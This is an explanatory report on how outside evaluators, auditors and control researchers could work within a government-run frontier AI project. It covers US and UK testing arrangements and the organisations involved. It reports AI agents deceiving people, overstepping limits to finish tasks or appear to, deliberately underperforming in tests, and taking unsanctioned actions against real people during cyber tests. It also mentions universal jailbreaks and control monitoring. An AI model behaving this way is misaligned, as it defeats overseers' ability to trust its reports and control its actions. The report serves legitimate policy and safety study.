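# Outside evaluators, auditors, control researchers and universities in a national frontier AI project

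## What is a national frontier AI project, and why would it need outside experts?

A national frontier AI project, or national project, is a programme in which a government directs the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Private companies now build these models and decide what to train, how fast, and who may examine the result. In a national project, government officials would make most of those decisions. But much of the expertise in testing models for danger is in small nonprofits, specialist firms and universities, and a project as secret as a military programme could easily exclude these outside experts.

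Such a project could take three main forms. The most complete is centralisation, where one project under direct government control does all the country's frontier development. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that a government could do this without seizing the companies. Under the Defense Production Act, the US president can compel firms to accept contracts and control the supply of materials and facilities. If the government took up most of the available computing power this way, nobody else could train a frontier model. It is debatable whether Congress and the courts would allow this.

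A government could also back one developer with its money, chips and security services, while the company kept its own staff and management. Or it could enter a public-private partnership with several firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches a partnership led by the United States and open to its allies. It would begin with a pilot, move frontier training to heavily guarded sites, and bring in the remaining projects later. Belfield thinks it would have more legitimacy than a megaproject run by one state or by large technology companies.

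One form can turn into another, since a partnership might become full nationalisation as the stakes rise. The form also affects who is left outside. With one chosen developer, an evaluator would still work with a company under a familiar kind of contract. Under full centralisation, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, the project may have drafted in most of the companies' employees. Nonprofits and universities would then hold a much larger share of the remaining independent expertise.

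### What exists in December 2026

The best-known official proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members approved, is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission defines AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain. It asks for multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX rating", which gives defence orders top priority with suppliers. Neither measure covers testing. Since the companies would do the work under contract, the proposal is closer to a partnership than to a government laboratory.

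There is no public sign that any government has started such a project. The nearest American candidate is the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy. President Trump's order setting it up, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But the order directs the department to build a computing platform, train scientific foundation models on federal data, and use AI agents to speed up research in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. Companies still build the general-purpose frontier models, and the government is a user. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that industry partners have pledged $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar support.

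Genesis also has a much smaller budget than the Manhattan and Apollo programmes had. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, according to Wilkinson, and a Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis-related work. Other agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, put the yearly cost of the Manhattan and Apollo programmes at about 0.4 percent of US output, or $100 billion today.

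Genesis has 297 research projects involving 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The order requires strict vetting of outside collaborators who want access to the platform. So the department is already working out how to admit many outside bodies to a government AI system, though for science and without a frontier developer's secrets at stake.

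Otherwise the administration has continued to cooperate with AI companies. The vice president has praised working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that officials are developing undisclosed safety measures with the companies, and that lawmakers complain the strategy is ad hoc. President Trump has also floated an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force (Graham, 2026, *Trump floats creating an ‘AI Force’*). Commentators disagree about whether the government should go further. Ackerman argues for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, while Adam Thierer argues against government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. A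 national project is therefore a proposal under active debate, and any claim about how outsiders would fare in one has to be inferred from related cases.

### The work, and the secrets around it

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. For example, it might test whether a model could guide an amateur through designing and deploying a biological weapon from start to finish. An audit checks a developer's claims and practices on safety and security against stated criteria. If a developer has promised to test every model before its own staff use it, an auditor would ask for the logs and look for any model that staff used before it was tested.

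AI control research is the study of safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if a model is working against its developers. In a typical set-up, a weaker, trusted model reads the code a stronger model writes and passes anything suspicious to a person, and the researchers then measure how much sabotage gets through. Red-teaming means testing a model or a safeguard by attacking it, and it can be used in any of the other kinds of work. Anthropic, for instance, has a team that runs experiments to show how the company's own methods for making models behave as intended could fail.

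All this work happens near two things worth stealing, model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. Weights are large files on guarded machines, but an algorithmic secret may be short enough for someone to memorize.

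### Two studies of the scenario

Two works directly address the prospect of a national frontier AI project. Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to limit the damage if a centralised project goes ahead, without taking a position on whether one is likely or desirable. Drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, she proposes seven safety features, including emergency pauses, an oversight board and internal audit.

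The other work is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda of about 400 questions by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. The team argues that nobody should start a US national project. It expects such a project to race, which it argues would leave too little time to notice problems, let alone solve them. It rates the risks of war, of humans losing control of AI, and of lasting authoritarian rule as high, and only misuse as low. It prefers an internationally coordinated halt.

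The team nevertheless thinks a project is likely enough to plan for. It asks which "good institutions" a project should carry over from the companies, and names evaluations, safety teams, attempts to break the developer's own safety methods, and arrangements for transparency. It advises improving these now so that a project inherits better versions. This advice does not depend on the team's pessimism, because a government that starts a project in a hurry will have little time to design new testing arrangements and will probably use whatever ones already exist.

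### Would it be enough to hire the experts?

The most serious alternative to outside evaluators is to hire the same people as project staff. Staff can watch the work as it happens, under one set of security rules, and the project doesn't have to protect a second organisation's computers. Hastings-Woodhouse leans towards this approach. She places the audit and risk-monitoring teams inside the project and treats independent bodies such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI mainly as places to find qualified people. The MIRI team also thinks insiders should probably run drills and other tests of the project's safety protocols.

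A national project might still want outsiders for their scarce skills, their independence from the builders, a second result to compare with its own, and public trust.

Skilled testers are scarce. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that few people know both AI and auditing, and the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, lists certification for AI auditors among the things that still need development. But scarcity is mostly a reason to hire, since a government in a hurry will want the few good testers full time. That leaves the people it cannot hire: foreign nationals who fail to get a clearance, professors who will not leave their posts, and those who share MIRI's view of the project and might agree to test it but would refuse to build it. This group may be small, but it could include some of the testers most inclined to look for problems.

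Independence is a stronger reason to use outside experts, and it matters more in a national project. When a government tests a company's model, the tester and the builder answer to different people, but if the government builds the model, its own testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), answers to the same president as the project. Staff inside the project would be under even more pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that, without robust safeguards, organisational incentives will favour people whose safety assessments are less cautious.

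Testers inside government could also be independent of the project. US agencies have inspectors general, who are on the government payroll but have a legal right to records and can issue subpoenas. An office of that kind could be more independent of the project than a nonprofit funded entirely by the project's contracts. The argument from independence therefore supports having a tester whose pay and job the project's leaders do not control. An outside organisation is one way to get that, if its funding comes from elsewhere.

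The case for a second result rests on how poor the tests are. A model may recognise that it is in a test and underperform on purpose, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that the field does not know how to put an upper limit on what a model can do. How much a second test helps depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the first. Suppose each of two tests misses a dangerous capability with probability *p*, and the correlation between their failures is *r*. The chance that both miss it is then

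*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, both tests miss the danger 4 percent of the time when their failures are unrelated (*r* = 0). This rises to 12 percent when *r* is 0.5 and 20 percent when *r* is 1, which is no better than a single test. Two tests will also raise more false alarms than one.

A second team inside the project could supply some of this benefit, but it would tend to share the first team's software, briefings and ideas about where to look, which raises *r*. Outsiders with their own methods should do better, though they would add very little if they only reran the project's test suite. Of the four reasons, this one seems to hold up best in this comparison, provided the outsiders design their own tests.

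Public trust is harder to judge. Chessen and Martell argue that secret, militarised and centralised development would be the surest way to feed suspicion of AI. As a warning, they cite nuclear power, which by their count caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but still lost public support. They would prefer to follow the Apollo programme's openness. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies in general are misdirecting AI policy.

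Project staff bound by secrecy can do little to ease such suspicion, because the public hears from them only what the project allows. An outside evaluator under the same restrictions could do little more. Outsiders can therefore build public trust only if they may publish something, even a short verdict without details, and if the public has some reason to believe they could have published an unfavorable one. Neither condition would hold by default in a classified project.

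On balance, hiring looks like the right answer for most of the daily testing. But the project also needs a smaller number of people whom its leaders cannot dismiss, who use their own methods, and who can report to someone outside the project.

### More access, more ways out

Those people would need access to the models, which puts testing in tension with security. Belfield expects independent tests to require structured access to a model and perhaps its weights. A tester who can only type questions may be unable to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous skill or is declining to show it. Retraining the model or inspecting its inner workings gives the tester more evidence. But each grant of access adds an account, a machine or a person through which weights or algorithmic secrets could leak. In its 2025 agenda, the MIRI team judged the companies' security to be far short of what would stop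 a determined state, and listed as an open question which kinds of research need which kinds of access.

The conflict hardly arises for some work. Hastings-Woodhouse would place research on verifying international AI agreements outside the core project, perhaps at a national laboratory, with lighter clearances, because people can develop verification technology without access to the models. Evaluation and control research is harder to move out because its subject is the model itself.

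## How do governments already test frontier models they did not build?

The American and British governments test frontier models before public release. Companies own these models and share them by agreement, so officials see what the developers are willing to show. A national project would probably inherit the tests, staff and links to outside bodies that have developed around these agreements.

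### CAISI and its agreements

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up under an October 2023 executive order. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or cover every frontier developer.

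A standards agency needs outside specialists to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. The institute therefore set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with members from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Ten national laboratories joined at the start, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026, according to NIST, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. Contractors run most of the national laboratories, so the taskforce already draws partly on people outside the civil service.

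President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on his first day back in office, but the institute survived with a narrower brief. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* criticises regulation "under the guise of national security" and tells the new centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI would also lead the government's unclassified evaluations and study foreign models. By October 2026 the centre had been renamed CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same tasks as Lutnick's statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of the centre's agreements date from when it was called CAISI.

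CAISI's largest expansion of testing came on 5 May 2026, with new agreements covering Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding. CAISI therefore had working arrangements with five of the leading American developers. Chris Fall had only just become its director, after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, left the post within four days, reportedly under pressure.

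Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI may test models before release, assess them again afterwards, and do joint research with the developers. When the agreements were announced, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which show what an attacker could get by bypassing a model's refusals. Staff from across government can join an evaluation, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where testers can use secret questions.

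These are generous terms for a voluntary scheme, though NIST does not say how long CAISI has with each model, whether it ever receives the weights, or what happens if a result is bad. The agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that disagreed with a finding could presumably release the model anyway, unless another part of government intervened.

CAISI needs no such agreement for a model whose weights anyone can download. It has assessed several Chinese models this way, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of Z.ai's GLM-5. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of Moonshot AI's model that CAISI ran jointly with its British counterpart. CAISI can study these open models for as long as it likes, but it needs the developer's consent to test the strongest American models.

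### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second scheme alongside CAISI's, led by the security agencies and limited to hacking (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 allowed 60 days to set it up and put three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They must consult NIST, CAISI's parent, among other bodies.

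They must first develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the director's double role in helping to set the standard and applying it. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", which is the only mention of researchers in section 3.

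The rest of the scheme is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

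The 30 days in the order come before the developer's planned release to the trusted partners. News reports usually describe them as a period before public release, but the public would normally wait longer. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply. Three days is very little time to test a system that can work on its own for hours at a stretch.

The order's stated purpose for "trusted partners" is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A bank or an electricity company would get the model early to find and fix holes in its own software before attackers had the same tool. The government could also name an outside testing organisation as a partner, but the order doesn't call for this, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that there are no published criteria for who qualifies.

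Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not have created such a requirement through this order anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would support one and the courts would quickly block it.

The Congressional Research Service says dangerous models could be missed if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The criteria seem narrow by design, since the threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would fall outside the order, and the government would test it only under CAISI's separate agreements. The Service also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those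 systems a target, and that companies may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-teaming.

### The framework of August 2026

The administration says it finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but has not published it. Most of what is known comes from unnamed officials and people in the companies. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and that the threshold for covered models is classified. The framework itself is apparently unclassified, but a White House official told Axios that this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

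On 4 August officials went through the framework with a wider group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear which trusted partners would get early access and whether any foreign government could be one. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, the contents were expected to mirror the evaluations already under way. If so, the framework may have changed who controls the testing more than the testing itself. The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with other governments.

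Analysts also dispute how voluntary the scheme is. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the public market until the company had worked with the government on their security. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to, and launched it broadly in July after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics, reaches much the same view.

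Just Security's legal point and the critics' practical one can both be right. The order creates no licence, but the government showed in June that it could halt a release under export-control law, which gives developers good reason to cooperate. Two cases are too few to tell whether the government would use this power regularly. They do suggest that its weak point is limited access to information, since it can stop a finished product but no published rule gives it a right to see what a company is training or using internally.

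### What outside bodies contribute

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI published in October 2026, is the clearest recent example of an outside body contributing to government testing. Scale built it under a February 2025 research and development agreement with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale had the staff and experience to build a large test. The government remains responsible for interpreting the results and making policy from them.

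DualChem has 600 realistic questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. The answers could serve a good or a bad purpose. For instance, a question might be about a process that could make either a useful material or a dangerous one. Earlier benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to spot and refuse. Scale keeps the DualChem questions private because a model trained on them could score well from memory.

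Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically answered around half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. More worryingly, the models' ratings of how serious a question was often differed from the experts', and models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often as risk rose and benefit fell, but found no such relationship.

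These results help show where safeguards are weak. Scale also wanted to study uplift, the extra ability a novice gains from a model, but the results are less informative about that. Measuring uplift directly would require comparing how far people get on a task with and without the model. NIST has a draft guide to uplift studies open for public comment until February 2027. Scale also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cared about.

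Other outside bodies have similar agreements. A presentation by NIST (2026) names the nonprofits METR, RAND and SecureBio, the think tank CSIS, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Illinois, along with a NIST-run consortium of more than 290 other organisations. It lists CAISI's gains as private benchmarks, proprietary data on how AI is spreading, and the ability to share benchmarks that CAISI has improved. It does not list access to unreleased models for the outside bodies. CAISI has also signed an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing across organisations without exposing the underlying data. Such software might one day make it easier to grant that access.

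So in the American system, outsiders mostly supply tests and the government runs them on unreleased models. Evaluators who want to examine an unreleased model themselves have to ask the company. Companies may soon grant more of this access. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed with a White House task force to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

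### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also works by agreement with the companies, but it has a broader research programme and publishes more about its resources. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the intelligence agency GCHQ. It is part of a government department, but its founders designed it to hire and work like a start-up, which may be why it could recruit people the civil service would normally struggle to attract.

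AISI tests models before and after release and had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review*, by its director (Beaumont, 2025). Besides misuse in cyber-attacks and biology, it studies whether models behave as intended, whether they could copy themselves, and how people could keep control of a model that is somewhat misaligned. It has also tried methods for detecting models that hide their abilities during tests. CAISI's published remit does not mention most of this work.

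AISI's red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic exposed dozens of weaknesses in their biological safeguards, including "universal" jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many requests. An exercise with the security company Gray Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. AISI also has over £15 million to award in research grants, and it gives away testing software that academics, companies and other governments use, including Inspect for running evaluations and ControlArena for control experiments. A university group can therefore develop a control test on an open model in the same software that a government tester later uses on a secret one.

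Removing safeguards also creates risks. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, as MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports. According to Eastern Eye, nobody was harmed, but AISI acknowledged that it should not have allowed unrestricted internet access without closer supervision. It halted some testing, including work on Anthropic's Mythos, and tightened its controls. Any evaluator who receives a model without its safeguards, even a well-funded government institute, risks letting it reach the outside world.

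AISI's access to new models has depended on the US government as well as on the companies. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, explains that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, and withdrew the request in October. The request interrupted the British institute's work even though it had the staff, the money and a record of finding flaws that companies wanted to fix.

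### If the government owned the model

A national project could take over much of this testing system. CAISI and the agencies in TRAINS have experience testing models in classified settings and with the safeguards off. Tests such as DualChem would also work on a government model. METR, RAND and the universities already have their research agreements with the government, so these would not lapse if a company lost control of its models to the project, though they would have to be rewritten for secret work.

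Government ownership would also remove the weakest part of the present system, which is officials' dependence on a developer's consent and a 30-day window. Officials could test a model repeatedly during training, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, and keep it for as long as a difficult test required. The rules that protect a company's intellectual property from the government would lose most of their purpose, but state secrecy would replace them and could restrict outsiders more.

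Executive Order 14409 ties the timing of tests to the developer's plan to release a model, but a national project might never release its strongest models. It might use them straight away to write its own code, where a misaligned model could do harm long before the project considered a launch. The project would need to choose other points for testing, such as before its staff first use a model or each time training passes a set amount of computing. It would also need tests for more than hacking and weapons, and AISI's work on control is closer to what it would require than the NSA's cyber benchmark.

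An evaluator that CAISI does not need can now approach OpenAI, and if OpenAI refuses, Anthropic or Google. In a fully centralised project, outsiders would lose these options, because one owner would control access to every frontier model in the country. A partnership with several companies would preserve some of that choice, provided the companies could still sign their own testing contracts. Foreign testers would be in an even weaker position, as AISI's experience in September suggests.

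Outside groups could still supply tests without seeing the model, and this is the easiest contribution for a secretive project to accept. But Scale discovered that models recognise risky questions and answer them anyway because it could run DualChem on about 30 models itself and read the answers. An outside group that gave a test to a classified project and heard nothing back could not find out whether the questions were flawed, whether the model had cheated, or whether the project had run the test at all.

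## Which outside organisations could do the evaluation, auditing and control research?

If a national project let outsiders do more than supply test questions, it would have at least six jobs for them: testing for dangerous capabilities, testing for deception and other misaligned behaviour, red-teaming the safeguards, control research, auditing safety and security practices, and testing the project's own information security. No organisation does all six. The people with the most experience doing this work on frontier models are mostly at small nonprofits and start-ups, many in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. The FFRDCs, research centres that universities and nonprofits run for the US government, have more staff with security clearances and more secure buildings, but they have published much less about testing frontier models.

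### Testing what a model can do

Tests of autonomous AI research aim to measure how much of a developer's engineering and research a model could do without people. A model that could do most of it might help build its successors faster than anyone could check them.

METR probably has the most experience with this work. Beth Barnes founded the Berkeley nonprofit after leaving OpenAI in 2022. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark made with the research group Epoch AI, in which an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. By mid-2026 agents could finish tasks of this kind that would take a person weeks. METR also set eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack its own infrastructure. It found agents much weaker at work that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

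Biology and chemistry need different testers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is one of the evaluators named in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced funding that METR shares with RAND, a policy research institute, for testing dangerous capabilities. Scale AI built the DualChem chemistry benchmark. But the national laboratories in the TRAINS Taskforce are better placed to judge whether a model's answer would fill a real gap in a weapons programme, because that question may be classified.

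The project would have the widest choice of outside organisations for hacking tests. AISI and CAISI run them, the security start-up Irregular has run them on OpenAI and Anthropic models, and large defence contractors have relevant staff. One of these contractors, Booz Allen, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI said in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations fail to measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its responses vary.

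No capability test can show that a model is safe. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that small changes to a prompt can change the results a lot, and that AISI itself says evaluations cannot yet certify a system. They also describe an argument by Luca Righetti, an AI policy researcher, that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. Failing a test is reassuring only if the test measured the model's full ability, so the project would also need people who can detect deliberate underperformance.

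### Testing whether it misbehaves

Apollo Research, which started in London, specialises in studying whether models deceive the people who build and use them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, assessing whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire for related work at the same time, in November 2026.

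Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. A national project might well want such help but should count it as extra staff, because a team that reports mainly to the developers cannot do much to check them.

METR used a different method for its first Frontier Risk Report, which studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It drew on real incidents and put little weight on benchmarks of misbehaviour or staged demonstrations. Some of the incidents were public, some had been reported to METR privately by companies, and some came from its own tests, where agents had cheated. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish,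 or to look as if they had. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

This method depends on developers sharing records of their own failures. A project that withheld its incident log from outsiders would lose much of the benefit of METR's skill, even if it gave METR generous access to the model.

### Testing the safeguards

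Red-teaming is probably the easiest of the six jobs to fill. A project can judge red-teamers by whether their jailbreaks work, and people can practise on models whose weights are public. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has attacked AI agents in an exercise with AISI. FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, also looks for ways around the safeguards of leading models.

Control researchers assume that the model itself may be trying to defeat its safeguards. They design monitoring, measure how well the monitors work, and list weaknesses for the developer to fix. Redwood Research, another Berkeley nonprofit, did much to establish the field, and METR now works in it too. METR tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 and, with a Redwood employee, OpenAI's in October.

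The field is so small that people move between its organisations. METR now lists Ryan Greenblatt, lead author on Redwood's best-known early control paper, among its technical staff. Moves like this spread scarce skills, but they raise the chance that two organisations will look for weaknesses in the same places. If a project hired both METR and Redwood to get a second result, their errors might be more correlated than it expected.

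### What an audit adds

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation operating it, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. A frontier AI audit includes both, and outsiders need deep access to non-public information to carry one out.

If a developer has promised to test models before its own staff use them, an evaluator would run the tests. An auditor would check whether staff used any models that hadn't been tested, whether the version tested was the version they used, who saw the results, and whether a bad result would have stopped staff from using the model.

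The paper's proposed audits cover four risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security failures, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. A national project with no public product might have little need to audit for the last. Auditors would examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and how the developer uses it, and how people make decisions.

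Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation because an accurate finding about one part can be misleading about the whole. An auditor might approve the safest model while the developer runs a riskier one elsewhere. A developer might loosen a filter or add a tool after the test, so that the system in use is no longer the one tested. Components that are safe alone might be dangerous together. The public service might be well defended while the model weights are stored on a poorly guarded server. In a national project, secrecy would make the first mistake especially easy, because teams might not know which models the others were running.

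The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much anyone can rely on an audit. The costs are the paper's rough estimates for auditing a company.

| Level | Time and cost | What an auditor could conclude | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Standard tests of one system found no dangerous ability, and its paperwork has no glaring gaps | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
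| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | The developer ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The developer has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampered monitoring equipment or hardware; collusion between several parties |
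| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The developer is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Evasion techniques and cryptographic flaws that nobody yet knows about |

The levels differ most in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the developer tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-3 gives them full access to the models and authority to examine any system or decision, and someone other than the developer must pay them. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections, several independent teams, and hardware that lets auditors verify what it has run. It would probably need government involvement and perhaps security clearances.

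In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 might follow by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly in early and late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Although several of them work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit from a larger market for audits, they are frank about how little today's audits can establish.

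These recommendations look too weak for a national project. Classification would let officials hide a failed test or a secret training run more easily than any company can, and auditors working at AAL-1 would take their word that there was none. More demanding audits would cost very little by the standards of such a project, even at several million dollars a year, but nobody yet knows how to do them.

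### METR's own view of auditing

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a 2024 statement, says that METR never intended to claim to have audited anything, and that nobody should regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. METR did that work under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings with outsiders and no formal expectation that the results would affect a release. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. For example, OpenAI had not let the testers retrain GPT-4 or see the final version. METR's priority was to develop tests that others could use, including government auditors.

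METR now describes its work as "measurement research and applied assessments" and still does not call itself an auditor, but its work has become more like auditing. It publishes its assessments, and the companies give it far more access than before. It has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, checking the company's own arguments and evidence. Brundage and colleagues count the first of these reviews, of a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, among the earliest AAL-1 audits. METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers in that review on trust, which fits the description of AAL-1.

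A METR employee, Sato, likewise said that its published evaluation of GPT-5 was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact", and that it was reasonable for OpenAI to review the text before publication. A government therefore shouldn't assume that METR would agree to be its official auditor. METR might prefer to test models and leave certification to others.

### What an FFRDC is, and what it could do

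An FFRDC is a research centre that a university, nonprofit or firm runs under a long-term contract with a US agency, its sponsor. Federal procurement rules reserve this status for lasting needs that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. The sponsor gives the centre more access to government data than an ordinary contractor gets, including other companies' confidential information. In return, the centre must avoid conflicts of interest and accept limits on its work for anyone else, and it may not bid against companies for ordinary federal contracts.

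The Federation of American Scientists, which wants FFRDCs to become official assessors under Executive Order 14409, names four candidates:

- the National Security Engineering Center, run by MITRE, a nonprofit with main offices in Virginia and Massachusetts
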